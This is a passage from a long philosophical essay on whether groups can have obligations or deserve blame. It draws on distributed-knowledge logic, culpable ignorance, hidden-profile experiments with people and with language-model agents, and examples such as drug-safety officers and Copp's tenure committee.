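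Björnsson and Finlay's own solution is that people who deliberate mainly want to protect what they value, such as the miners' lives, and want true "ought" judgements only as a means to that. An adviser can help by giving them a better basis for their decision, even if she doesn't correct a false judgement. Suppose the physicist's data are hard to interpret, so that the rescuers have a 1% chance of misreading them and blocking neither shaft. Without the data, they would be certain to answer their own question correctly. By sharing the data, she makes a wrong answer slightly more likely but raises the average number of miners saved from 9 to 9.99, so she should plainly speak up. On this account, when she says "No", she is rejecting the rescuers' decision in light of the better information, not their original claim.

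Kolodny and MacFarlane, who are relativists, hold that the physicist and the rescuers disagree about a single claim, whose truth depends on the information of whoever assesses it. Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, describes the meaning they give such sentences as neutral between bodies of information. On this view, "The company ought to keep selling" is true as assessed by an officer with one alarm and false as assessed by an auditor who has read all three reports.

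Björnsson and Finlay answer that relativism does no better at connecting advice with deliberation, because the officer wants to know what is true relative to her information and the auditor tells her what is true relative to his. They also point out that after the rescue, people who have learned where the miners were can still say that the rescuers were right to block neither shaft. Relativists can allow for this by letting people assess a claim relative to information other than their own. Björnsson and Finlay concede that the dispute may be a stalemate and that the two views may differ mainly in terminology.

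### Whose knowledge matters for "might"

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about "might", and some already use a group's distributed knowledge as the standard. MacFarlane (2008), in *Epistemic Modals Are Assessment-Sensitive*, describes an example of Paul Teller's in which two detectives are investigating McRich's murder. One knows that McRich's nephew was ten miles away all evening. The other knows the murder took place between 7 and 8 p.m. Each thinks the nephew might be the murderer. When they compare notes, they naturally say that they were wrong and that his guilt had only seemed possible. Teller's explanation is that "might" concerned what the two of them knew together.

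Ian Hacking went further and included what people could find out. In his example, the mate of a salvage ship misreads an old log and says a wreck may be in a certain bay. Nobody knows otherwise, but a more careful reading would have shown that the wrecked ship had sunk at least 30 miles further south. Hacking thinks what the mate said was false, because a "practicable investigation" would have ruled it out.

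Likewise, if either officer in the case of the contaminated batch says "This batch might be clean", the statement is false on Teller's account, because what they know together rules it out. It is also false on Hacking's account if asking the colleague counts as a practicable investigation. The three alarms are different, because even together they leave a 23% chance that the medicine is safe. To apply these accounts to the alarms, we have to extend them from what a group's information rules out to what it makes probable.

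MacFarlane argues that these standards make ordinary statements seem rash. Each detective has reason to think that the other knows something he doesn't, yet each can properly say that the nephew might have done it. Hacking's mate could sensibly say that the wreck might be in the bay or might be further south, and suggest checking the log before anyone dives. The relevant group also seems to have no natural limit. Two research teams that have never heard of each other could meet in a bar and argue about whether a species of snail might live in Hawaii. They would seem to be discussing the same question, so the first team's earlier statements would have had to cover the evidence of strangers.

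Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies try to avoid choosing a single group. *CIA Leaks* sets out problems for relativism about "might", and *'Might' Made Right* (2011) argues that it is often indeterminate whose information counts. On MacFarlane's (2010) account of their view in *Epistemic Modals*, an officer who says "This batch might be clean" puts forward several claims at once, about what she knows, what her colleague knows and what they know together. She may say it if she has good grounds for at least one of these claims. Her colleague may reject it if he has good grounds to think the strongest claim he can judge is false. She can then retract her statement or insist on the weaker claim about her own knowledge.

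MacFarlane objects that this lets speakers decide afterwards what they are held to. For example, a company spokesperson who said that a batch might be clean could later decide that the statement meant only "as far as I knew".

### Before, during and after the call

Suppose the three officers have a single call in which they report their alarms one at a time. The table shows whether it is true, on each view, that the company ought to keep selling or, at the inquiry, that it ought to have kept selling.

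| View | In an officer's private thoughts before the call | During the call, after one report | At an inquiry that has all three reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectivism, if the medicine is harmful | False | False | False |
| Contextualism, using what the speakers know between them | True | False | Depends on whether the speaker means the officers' separate information or all three reports |
| Relativism, with each person using her own information | True | True | False, unless the inquiry adopts an officer's information |

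After one report, the two listeners each know of two alarms and put the probability of harm at 46%, so a relativist would say they can still accept the claim. After the second report, the officer who hasn't spoken knows of all three alarms and should reject the claim, while her colleagues should keep accepting it until she speaks. On the contextualist view, the claim was false from the start of the call.

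### Whether shifting standards explain blame

People blame the company for something it did or failed to do at a particular time, so if a sentence later becomes false or someone has to retract it, that doesn't show that anyone was at fault. MacFarlane separates whether someone made a statement responsibly from whether she must retract it. If Alex says that Billy's keys might be in the drawer and they aren't, she may have to retract the claim, but it would be unfair to criticise her for making it. Similarly, the officer who opened the call by saying "We ought to keep selling" should retract that once she has heard the other reports, but this doesn't settle whether she should have phoned her colleagues a week earlier.

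An inquiry can also have information that nobody could have had at the time, such as ten years of patient records showing that a medicine that had seemed safe damages the liver. Contextualists and relativists can both allow the inquiry to say that, relative to those records, the company ought to have withdrawn the medicine, although nobody would deserve blame.

To decide about blame, the inquiry has to go back to the information of the time. Björnsson and Finlay expect this, since they think we usually judge a past decision by the information the agent had. That information is clear enough for one rescuer at a mine, but for the drug maker it could be the single alarm that each officer had, the three reports in their separate offices, or what two phone calls would have revealed. A contextualist can find a true "ought" sentence for each of these, and can explain how an officer who says "I did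 what I ought to have done" and an inquiry that says "The company ought to have withdrawn it" may both be right. But this doesn't settle which of the three makes it fair to blame the company.

A contextualist could answer that the purpose of the conversation determines which information is relevant. When people are working out whom to blame, the relevant information is what the company could reasonably have found out. That gives a plausible result for the three officers, because the calls would have been so easy to make. But to apply this view, the inquiry must first judge that the officers could reasonably have been expected to phone each other, or that the company should have collected their reports.

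## Whether a group can act on evidence nobody has put together

An inquiry that blames the drug maker for not combining its three reports assumes that it could have combined them. Most philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can". The four positions first disagree about what the company had to be able to do. An objectivist requires only that it could have withdrawn the medicine, which it plainly could. Someone who bases the company's obligation on its pooled evidence requires that it could have acted on all three reports. An individualist asks whether each officer could have done her part, given what she knew.

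### What the officers know between them

Logicians define *distributed knowledge* using possible worlds, the different ways things might be. Each member of a group can rule out some worlds but not others. The group has distributed knowledge of *p* when *p* is true in every world that no member can rule out.

In the case of the contaminated batch, suppose there are two factories, F and G, and everyone knows that G is clean. In fact, the batch came from F, which is contaminated.

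| World | First officer (knows the origin) | Second officer (knows the state of F) | Is the batch contaminated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From F, F contaminated | Can't rule it out | Can't rule it out | Yes |
| From F, F clean | Can't rule it out | Rules it out | No |
| From G, F contaminated | Rules it out | Can't rule it out | No |
| From G, F clean | Rules it out | Rules it out | No |

Only the first world is consistent with the two officers' combined knowledge, and in that world the batch is contaminated. So the officers have distributed knowledge that the batch is contaminated, although neither officer alone can rule out that it is clean.

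The definition of distributed knowledge doesn't require that anyone will combine the information, or even that anyone could. In *Comparing Knowledge*, Baltag and Smets (2025) call distributed knowledge a potential attitude, meaning what the members could come to know if they pooled all their information and drew the consequences. In one of their examples, a closed box contains a penny and a quarter. Alice knows which side of the penny faces up, Bob knows which side of the quarter does, and Charles knows only whether the two coins match. None of them knows how both coins lie, but any two of them have enough information between them to work it out. If nobody did, each could fairly say that the other two could have done it alone. The drug officers couldn't say this, because the case for withdrawal needs all three alarms.

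The three officers don't have distributed knowledge that the medicine is harmful, because it could be safe despite the alarms. They do have distributed knowledge that every office saw an alarm, and therefore that harm is 77% likely given the combined reports.

### When talking makes it common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group when it holds in every world that can be reached from the actual world by a chain of steps, where each step leads to a world that some member can't tell apart from the previous one. Before the officers in the batch case talk, at least one of them can't tell the actual world apart from a world where the batch is clean, so the contamination isn't common knowledge. If each then tells the other everything she knows, no chain of steps leads to a world with a clean batch, and the contamination becomes common knowledge.

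*Learning What Others Know* (Baltag and Smets, 2021) develops a logic for this act of sharing all one knows, including sharing with only some people when everyone knows who has access. If all the officers open their files to head office, head office then knows everything they know between them. The officers know that it does, without learning what is in one another's files. That is enough for withdrawing a medicine, because only the decision-maker needs the combined information.

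Talking doesn't always achieve this. Some distributed knowledge is about the members' own ignorance. The officers have distributed knowledge that the batch is contaminated and that neither of them knows it, but once they talk, the second half becomes false, so it can't become common knowledge. *Permissible Knowledge Pooling* (Dong 2024) discusses such sentences and adds that people can share only what they know, whereas the definition of distributed knowledge combines everything that they can't rule out. Distributed knowledge can therefore go beyond anything the members would reach by telling each other what they know. Baltag and Smets point out that the order of the announcements can matter too, because after one announcement a member may no longer be able to express something she could have expressed before.

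Sharing evidence can also be wrong. In Dong's main example, one of a company's servers links people to user IDs, and another links those IDs to the websites they visit. The company may sell a customer access to either server, but European data protection law forbids selling one customer access to both, since the customer could then see which sites each person visits. A drug maker's offices might likewise have to keep patients' records apart, but they could still tell each other whether they had seen an alarm.

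### Blame for what a group knew how to prevent

On a traditional view, an agent is responsible for an outcome only if it could have prevented it. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, argue that this ability isn't enough when information is incomplete. In their example, a self-driving truck with failed brakes is about to cross a car's path. The car's driver must either slow down or speed up to avoid a collision, but which one will work depends on the truck's exact speed, which she doesn't know. She slows down and they collide. Naumov and Tao don't blame her, because she had no way to know that speeding up would have worked. If the car had been driving itself and the truck had radioed its exact speed, the car would be to blame.

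They apply the same idea to coalitions, which can be any set of agents. A coalition is blamable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the coalition knew a strategy to prevent it. A coalition knows such a strategy, in their sense, if some combination of its members' actions would have prevented the outcome in every situation that the members couldn't jointly rule out, whatever anyone else did.

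Suppose the company wrongly sells the batch. The two officers know between them that withholding it is right, so they are blamable for the sale as a pair, though neither is blamable alone. The logic therefore allows a group to be to blame when no member is, but this result follows from a definition that an individualist can reject.

An individualist would object that the members don't have to know their own parts in the strategy. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Distributed Knowing How*, describe a patient with two illnesses and a doctor for each. The right treatment for either illness depends on whether the patient also has the other, and each doctor is sure only about her own. Liu and Wang say that the pair knows how to cure the patient, because the doctors' combined knowledge singles out one combination of treatments. But if the doctors can't talk, neither can tell which treatment to give, and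 they could choose the right ones only by luck. By Naumov and Tao's definition, the pair would still be to blame for failing. That is hard to reconcile with Naumov and Tao's verdict on the driver, who also had an option that would have succeeded but no way to identify it.

The definition also handles probabilities badly. If the outcome is that patients suffer liver damage, each officer could have prevented it in her region by withdrawing the medicine, whatever the facts, so she would be blamable even if no office had seen an alarm. If the outcome is that the company makes the wrong decision, nobody is blamable even after three alarms, since neither option is certain to be right. A definition that fit the drug maker's case would have to weigh how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be.

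Finally, any larger coalition that contains a blamable one is blamable too. The two officers and the mailroom together, for example, count as a coalition that knew how to prevent the sale, so blamability in this sense is a poor guide to whom to discipline. Naumov and Tao think it matches ordinary speech, as when a headline blames millennials for the decline of American cheese without implying that no millennial eats it.

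### Knowing how someone else could have prevented it

In *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, Naumov and Tao (2019) extend the logic to cases in which one coalition knew how another could have prevented an outcome. They start from the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in October 1969. Her killer, Prosenjit Poddar, had told a psychiatrist at the University of California that he intended to buy a gun and murder her, and the psychiatrist had told the campus police. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should have determined, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them. In Naumov and Tao's simplified version, Poddar's depression will peak in either October or November, and Tarasoff's parents can take her away for only one of those months. The parents have a strategy that would save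 her, but only the University, which knows the peak will come in October, knows which strategy it is.

The same can happen when members would have to combine their evidence to give the warning. Say two batches are about to ship and a warehouse manager has time to test one. One officer knows which factory made each batch, and another knows which factory is contaminated. Together they know which batch the manager should test, but neither could tell him alone. By Naumov and Tao's definition, the pair has a duty to warn him.

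To avoid blaming everyone in the building, one has to find the smallest coalition with the relevant knowledge. Naumov and Tao list four ways to do this. One is to find the smallest coalition that knew how the manager could have prevented the shipment, and another is to find the smallest that knew how anybody could have. The other two require that prevention itself take as few people as possible. Naumov and Tao let the choice among the four depend on the situation. The choice matters to individualists because two people may have known together how the manager could have prevented the shipment, while one of them knew by herself how somebody else could have.

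The logic does not represent the act of warning. Its verdict on the two officers is the same whether they sit at adjoining desks or have no way to reach each other or the manager. So the verdict shows who had the knowledge needed for a useful warning, but not whether they could have given one.

### Acting on the reports without combining them

In the theory of teams developed by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, members share a goal but have different information. Each follows a decision rule that tells her what to do given her own information, and the best set of rules is the one with the lowest expected loss for the team. A member must act the same way in any two situations she can't tell apart. Naumov and Tao require less, since their coalition's strategy may vary between any situations that its members could tell apart by pooling what they know. Liu and Wang's doctors know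 a strategy in Naumov and Tao's sense, but no pair of rules in Marschak and Radner's sense is certain to cure the patient.

Suppose the three drug officers can't communicate, but each has a button, and the company withdraws the medicine if enough of them press theirs. If either mistake counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.050 for never withdrawing the medicine, as before, and 0.032 for central filing.

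If withdrawal takes three presses and each officer presses when she has an alarm, the company leaves a harmful medicine on sale unless all three have alarms, for an expected loss of 0.05 × (1 − 0.8³) = 0.0244. It withdraws a safe one only if all three have false alarms, for an expected loss of 0.95 × 0.2³ = 0.0076. The total is again 0.032, so the buttons do as well as full pooling. When the company withdraws the medicine, nobody has seen more than one report, although anyone who knows the rule can then work out what the other two contained.

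| Presses needed | Loss if each officer presses on an alarm | Lowest loss that separate rules can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.464 | 0.050 |
| Two | 0.104 | 0.050 |
| Three | 0.032 | 0.032 |

If a single press is enough, the same behaviour is about nine times as bad as never withdrawing the medicine, because any one false alarm takes a safe medicine off the market. The officers then do best never to press. Requiring two presses still isn't enough. So whether officers who can't talk to each other can act on their combined evidence depends on how the company has wired the buttons. With the right wiring, the withdrawal isn't right merely by luck, even though nobody knew it was warranted. This is a problem for Lackey's objection from action.

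An individualist can explain this without saying that the company has an obligation. An officer's press makes a difference only if both colleagues press too. If they press only when they have alarms, an officer with an alarm can change the outcome only when all three have alarms, in which case the medicine is 77% likely to be harmful. So she is right to press, even though she thinks the medicine is probably safe and would vote against withdrawing it. Pressing reduces her expected loss by 0.078, exactly as much as asking both colleagues would.

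This reasoning assumes that her colleagues press when they get alarms. If they never press, she gains nothing by pressing, so three officers who all ignore their buttons are in a stable arrangement, with a loss of 0.050. Each neighbour at the burning building should go wherever the other goes, but an officer loses nothing by pressing in vain, so even a slight chance that her colleagues press on their alarms gives her enough reason to press on hers. (If she thought they might press without alarms, she would have to be more careful.) The individualist's explanation therefore works better here than it did for the neighbours, or for the households that had to take some trouble over their notes. It still leaves the choice between one press and three to whoever installs the buttons.

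### What has to pass between them

Most groups have no such buttons and have to talk. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) use language models as group members to study how much they have to say. For the three alarms, each officer needs to share only her odds of 4 to 19. The company can multiply the three odds, then divide twice by the starting odds of 1 to 19, because the product counts them three times. That gives (4/19)³ ÷ (1/19)² = 64/19, or 77%, the same probability someone would reach after reading all three reports. Averaging the three opinions would give 17%. The method works because the results are independent once we know whether the medicine is harmful. When three models each received a sensor reading of this kind, the formula recovered the correct probability from their answers in all 32 patterns that Chu and Shen tested.

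In other cases, pooling opinions doesn't help. If one agent knows which of two equally common connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived, each will put the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. They have to exchange the facts. In a test with more features, combining the models' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the underlying specifications gave it in all 60. The officers with the contaminated batch are in the same position as the connector agents, so asking each for her opinion of the batch could miss all the relevant evidence.

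Asking first helps when the person with the information can't tell which part of it matters. In another test, one model had a table of up to 64 entries and the other had the information about which entry they needed. With very short messages, the pair got all 100 cases right when the second model requested the entry, and 74 when the first had to send what it could without a request. But once the researchers compressed the table to fit into one message, requesting the entry brought no advantage. With a table of 1,024 entries, a model that had received the whole table still got 3 of 25 cases wrong, until the researchers gave it more room to reason. So a group can fail even when the person who decides has received everything relevant.

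### Groups of people

Psychologists have used a task called a hidden profile to test whether people pool scattered information. In a simple case, candidate A has four good qualities and candidate B has three. All three members of a group know B's three qualities and one of A's, and each knows one more of A's that the others don't. So each sees three points for B against two for A, although A is better.

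In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) ran an experiment of this kind as a simulated political caucus. When every member had all the information, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time. When the information was scattered among members, groups often failed to pool it, because they talked mainly about what everyone already knew and what supported their existing preferences. In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 such studies. According to the summary by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, groups discussed substantially more shared than unshared information, and were significantly less likely to find the best option than fully informed groups.

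Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three decide which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. These groups too talked more about what everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed.

Groups can fail to put their evidence together even when their members have a reason to try. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, gave the candidates' characteristics numerical ratings, so that nobody could disagree about what counted as a good quality, and paid people for choosing the best candidate. The groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Lightle and colleagues point to the limits of memory, since even people willing to share everything can share only what they remember. Forgetting is closer to inability than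 to neglect, though taking notes would solve the problem.

In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy on 138 groups of three, who chatted online about which of three candidates to hire. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate. In some groups, a language model that had not been given the candidates' qualities summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against early agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of the groups without the model and 56.5% of the groups with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

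Pooling may not explain all of the improvement, because a group whose members split counted as wrong, and the groups with help were much more likely to be unanimous. Six facts about the right candidate were each known to only one member. Groups without help brought up 1.7 of these on average, and groups in which the model addressed everyone brought up 2.3. Even with help, most of the scattered evidence about the best candidate was not shared.

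### Groups of language models

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one of them, four agents choose where to evacuate people to. They all know that a town lies beyond a tunnel, a city lies beyond a bridge, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. Each agent also knows something the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, the second that a dam upstream is about to release water, the third that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire is blocking the truck. Together, these facts leave only the hill, which they can still reach by its driveway. Each private fact seems harmless by itself, and nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

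Across 15 models released in 2025 or earlier, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7% of the time. On the three tasks given to both people and GPT-4.1, people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 23.3% for GPT-4.1. With all the facts, people were right 60.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 73.3%. Li and colleagues kept only generated tasks that GPT-4.1 could usually solve with full information and usually failed without it, so these percentages come from problems selected to show the effect.

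They then tried several changes on 18 of the tasks.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| One agent summarises every round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Agents exchange key facts and doubts for two rounds, then decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The models could evidently use the facts once they had them, but encouraging them to share was much less effective than a procedure that made them share. On the three tasks in Li and colleagues' test, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed brought their accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything brought it to 46.7%. Longer discussions didn't reliably help either, since accuracy was lower after 20 rounds than after 15. Discussion also helped larger groups less, adding 35 percentage points for three agents but less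 than one for seven. However, the larger groups worked on different tasks, with only five tasks for each group size.

Babu and colleagues had a separate program steer the discussion on HiddenBench. After each message, it estimates how uncertain, divided and repetitive the group is, then prompts a particular agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply new evidence. The program isn't given the correct answer. Across 12 models, including the more recent DeepSeek V4, accuracy averaged 83% with the best version of the program and 26% when the agents took turns. The comparison may not be exact, because the steered groups seem to have worked on fewer tasks. Almost all their scores are multiples of 1/45, whereas the groups that took turns seem to have worked on all 65 tasks. But the gap in accuracy is too large for this difference to explain all of it.

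Models also give extra weight to repetition. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026), the model that made a group's decision relied more on facts when labels showed that many agents had stated them. In a hidden profile, usually only one agent can state the fact that decides the question.

### Which ability an obligation requires

These results show that what a group can do depends heavily on what we hold fixed. The GPT-4.1 groups had the same members and the same facts when they got 3.7% of the tasks right as when they got 80% right. They could rarely act on their combined evidence if we hold their habits of discussion fixed, but they could do so most of the time if we count two rounds of exchanging facts as something they could have done.

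Philosophers who limit a group's evidence to what a working procedure can retrieve will say that the first groups lacked the evidence and the second groups had it. An individualist will credit whoever designed the procedure, and will excuse an agent that knew only about a supply truck and had no sign that this mattered. Blomberg and Petersson require that each member be able to identify the joint action as an option. An agent can hardly identify pooling as an option if it has never considered that the others may know different things, but it can if Li and colleagues have told it about the difference.

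A further experiment could test whether groups can organise themselves to use scattered evidence. Some groups would learn in advance that their information would be scattered and have time to agree on a way of sharing it. Others would follow a good procedure that someone else had designed. If both did equally well, ordinary groups could organise themselves, and it would be harder to excuse them for not doing so. If only the groups given a procedure did well, the ability to use scattered evidence would depend on the people who design procedures, and much of the responsibility would move to them. Neither Li and colleagues nor Córdova and colleagues let groups choose a procedure beforehand.

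No experiment can show which kind of ability "ought" implies. If it is enough that some combination of the members' actions would have turned out well, Liu and Wang's doctors ought to have cured their patient without speaking to each other. Few people will accept that if they think obligations should guide those who have them. If each member must already know her part, the drug officers had no joint obligation to withdraw the medicine on the morning of the alarms, even if they could easily have acquired one by phoning each other. A requirement between these two is that the members have available a set of actions, including asking and telling, that each can choose on her own information and that would probably lead to the right decision. The three officers meet it, because each had an alarm that made a call worthwhile. The doctors meet it only if they can talk, and the four agents in the evacuation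 task meet it only if something prompts them to compare what they know.

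## Whether a group can be at fault when no member is

Individualism would be false if a group could fail in a way that deserves blame even though every member shared and asked as she should. The group would have violated an obligation although its members had met all of theirs, so its obligation couldn't consist in their duties. Collins denies that this can happen with an organised group, because she thinks some member always fails when the group does. Philosophers who disagree usually describe members who didn't know the group was doing wrong, and argue that this ignorance excuses the members but not the group. Whether they are right depends on when ignorance is an excuse.

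### When ignorance doesn't excuse

A doctor who is late for golf skims a patient's chart, misses a note about a penicillin allergy and prescribes penicillin. The patient nearly dies. The doctor didn't know about the allergy, but he should have read the chart properly, so he has no excuse. By contrast, a guest whose host tells her that the tea is in the cupboard makes herself some black tea, not knowing that he was saving it for his mother's birthday. She could have found out by asking, as the doctor could have by reading, but so little was at stake that she didn't have to ask.

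Smith (1983), in *Culpable Ignorance*, calls an earlier failure like the doctor's a *benighting act*, because it causes the ignorance that later leads him to do wrong. We decide whether he is to blame for the prescription by tracing his ignorance back to how he read the chart. De Haan (2021), in *Collective culpable ignorance*, adds that a doctor has an excuse if a resident failed to record the allergy.

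Smith distinguishes three positions on whether blame for the benighting act extends to the later wrong. Conservatives say culpable ignorance does not excuse the later wrong, moderates say it partly excuses it, and liberals say it fully excuses it. Goodrich's *In Defense of Moderation* (2023) gives the example of Anne, a lifeguard who left her training for ten minutes to smoke and missed the instructions for resuscitating infants. She later uses the standard procedure on a drowning infant, who dies but would have survived with the correct one. Liberals blame her only for leaving the training. Smith argued in 1983 that the conservative and moderate positions depend on the assumption that luck can affect how much blame a person deserves, and now thinks no argument for either position is available.

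If liberals are right, managers at the drug maker who knew they should set up a reporting system but kept putting it off are to blame for the delay. They are equally to blame whether the medicine turns out to be harmful or safe. Someone who thinks the company is at fault but its members aren't would then have to find an earlier failure by the company that wasn't any member's failure.

Tracing can also go too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, who works at a fitness centre and presses what he thinks is a light switch. It starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John had thrown away the operating booklet without reading it. Some philosophers argue that he is to blame for the injury only if he knew that throwing the booklet away unread was wrong. If he didn't, we have to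 look for an earlier failure that explains his ignorance, and keep going back until we find one that he knew was wrong. Often there isn't one, so this argument would excuse a great many people, and most groups too unless we hold groups to a stricter test. Other philosophers think that laziness or arrogance is enough for blame, even if the person never realised she was doing wrong.

### Two scientists who keep quiet

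In De Haan's main example, evidence is scattered between John and Eve, two members of a think-tank that tries to protect the world from diseases. John has proved that a virus turns into a deadly hybrid in certain circumstances. Eve has proved that two other diseases are producing these circumstances in a particular environment. Together their results show that an outbreak is imminent. The think-tank expects its members to share what they know and to keep it confidential, but John and Eve each stay silent at meeting after meeting for fear that someone will steal their idea. The outbreak kills hundreds of people.

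According to de Haan, John isn't to blame for not knowing that an outbreak was coming, because he couldn't have worked it out without Eve's result, and she was withholding it. Eve has the same excuse. But the two of them could easily have found out together, so they are jointly culpable for their ignorance, although neither is individually culpable. De Haan thinks the same is true of their failure to prevent the outbreak.

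But both scientists are to blame, since each broke what de Haan calls a *duty of exchange*, a duty to share information that may matter to an important goal. So the example doesn't show that a group can be at fault when every member has done her duty. It is meant to show that John and Eve are together to blame for something worse than what either did alone. De Haan adds that one can accept this without believing that the pair had its own obligation. If so, the example doesn't refute the reduction, which is a claim about obligation.

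An individualist might go further and say that John is to blame for Eve's ignorance and Eve for John's. De Haan replies that John couldn't have made sure that Eve knew, because she might have heard his result and failed to draw the conclusion. His silence only deprived her of something she needed. If that were enough for blame, a secretary who forgot to book a laboratory would be to blame for a scientist's ignorance of the cure he would have found there. But the secretary's duty is to keep the bookings straight, whereas John's duty to share his results exists so that colleagues can draw conclusions from them. De Haan also says that the conclusion in this case wasn't hard to draw. John withheld what would probably have ended Eve's ignorance, and only because he feared a rival, so it seems fair to blame him for it.

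The three drug officers don't have John's excuse. He could not have learned Eve's result while she was determined to keep it from him, but an officer with an alarm could have learned her colleagues' results by phoning them.

### The bank, the chemical company and the laboratory

Simion and colleagues offer a case in which no member has done anything wrong. They compare three groups, each made up of Anna, Mary, George and Paul.

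In the first case, four people agree to rob a bank. Anna drives the car, Mary holds the gun, and George and Paul take the money. Each is to blame for the whole robbery, even Anna, who only drove. In the second case, the same four form a company that uses a certain chemical. George and Paul know that it is poisoning the local water supply. Anna and Mary think it is harmless, as most people do, and have done everything they could to check. The company is to blame, and so are George and Paul, but Anna and Mary aren't.

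In the third, the four are scientists who form a group called ScienceLab and develop a medicine. They do their work impeccably, but the medicine has horrible side effects that nobody discovers, because ScienceLab's safety checks are flawed. None of the scientists knows about the flaw, and it isn't their fault. Simion and colleagues say that ScienceLab is accountable for the side effects but none of the scientists is.

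Individualists can accept the verdicts about the people in the first two cases, because the bank robbers all knew what they were doing and two people at the chemical company kept quiet about the poison. Only the ScienceLab case is a problem for their view. Simion and colleagues explain that case by saying that a group with ScienceLab's social role should have had good safety checks, and so should have had the evidence those checks would have produced. They object to theories that identify a group's beliefs with its members' beliefs because, on those theories, "ScienceLab should have known" could only mean that the scientists should have known, which is false by stipulation.

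An individualist can reply that if none of the scientists should have known, and ScienceLab consists of nobody else, then perhaps ScienceLab couldn't have been expected to know either, and has an excuse. The example assumes the verdict that individualists reject, so the norm that applies to ScienceLab has to support that verdict. If the norm requires reasonable care over the checks, ScienceLab seems to have met it, provided its members all took such care. If it requires checks that work, ScienceLab broke it, but we don't usually blame someone who had no way of knowing they were breaking such a norm. A nurse who relies on a thermometer with a hidden defect ought to have had one that worked, but she isn't to blame for the wrong reading.

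Brown excuses a group that we could not reasonably have expected to know, and Simion and colleagues object that ScienceLab would then escape blame just because its capacity to know was poor. Whether that is a defect in Brown's account depends on why the capacity was poor. A doctor who can't read a chart because he left his glasses at home has no excuse, but one whose sight failed that morning without his noticing may have one. If ScienceLab put too little effort into its checks, Brown can still blame it for not setting up better ones. If nobody could have detected the flaw, Brown does excuse ScienceLab, but it is hard to see why that is wrong.

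### When more is at stake for the group

Another argument appeals to how much harm a mistake would do. The *Group Justification Thesis* takes Nathan Biebel's idea about when ignorance excuses a person and applies it to groups. According to the thesis, ignorance excuses a group if and only if the ignorance is justified. Whether it is justified depends on whether the group has looked into the matter as it should and on how strong its evidence is. The more harm a mistake would do, the stronger the evidence must be.

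In one example of the thesis, a company called Acme has developed an artificial hip. Extensive tests by its scientists make it very likely that the hip is safe, and Calvin, who runs the project, believes the results. Company policy also requires independent tests, but these take time, and Calvin has clients waiting and a bonus to earn. The board trusts him to decide. He starts selling the hips before the independent tests are finished, and those tests then reveal a high risk of severe and possibly deadly infection.

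Outside his job, Calvin would do hardly any harm by wrongly believing that the hip was safe, so the scientists' tests gave him enough evidence to believe it. They didn't give Acme enough, because Acme was going to sell the hips to hospitals. So Acme was culpably ignorant of the danger, although nobody at Acme was. Calvin still deserves blame for knowingly ignoring the policy, and the board deserves more for letting him when it knew that it shouldn't. The thesis therefore allows a group's ignorance to be culpable when no member's is, but it is compatible with Collins's claim that some member always fails.

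The argument depends on the disputed assumption that how bad a mistake would be can affect whether a belief is justified. Many epistemologists think it affects only what we should do with the belief. They can say that Acme and Calvin were equally justified in believing the hip was safe, and that the wrong was selling it on that evidence.

Even if the assumption is correct, the stakes seem to depend on the decision rather than on who makes it. Suppose the scientists' tests left a 1% chance that the design was defective, and Acme would sell 10,000 hips before anyone found out. On average, 100 patients would then receive a defective hip. Calvin could ignore that figure if he were making a small bet with a colleague about the test results. But it mattered as much to his decision about whether to sell as it did to Acme's, so his evidence was too weak for that decision too.

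A supporter of the thesis can answer that people find it hard to grasp what is at stake for their group. Jurors who have never been arrested, for example, may not understand what a conviction would do to an innocent defendant. That difficulty is a good reason for explicit policies like Acme's. But a juror who convicts on weak evidence because she can't imagine prison has still made a mistake of her own.

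### A verdict that no member reached

Voting can make a group's view differ from its members' views, even if the members understand the stakes. In an example of David Copp's, a tenure committee takes majority votes on separate requirements, such as excellence in research, teaching and service, and reaches a verdict that none of its members accepts.

| | Excellent research? | Excellent teaching? | Excellent service? | Tenure? |
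|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the candidate doesn't deserve tenure, the committee has made a mistake, even though every member would have refused him. Copp uses such cases to argue that a group can have an obligation or deserve blame when none of its members does. Kirk Ludwig and Seumas Miller criticised the argument in 2007, and Copp answered them in *The Collective Moral Autonomy Thesis* (2012). Ludwig objects to inferring from such verdicts that group agents exist. For a reductionist like Ludwig, any fault in the committee's decision must lie in what its members did, including their use of this voting method.

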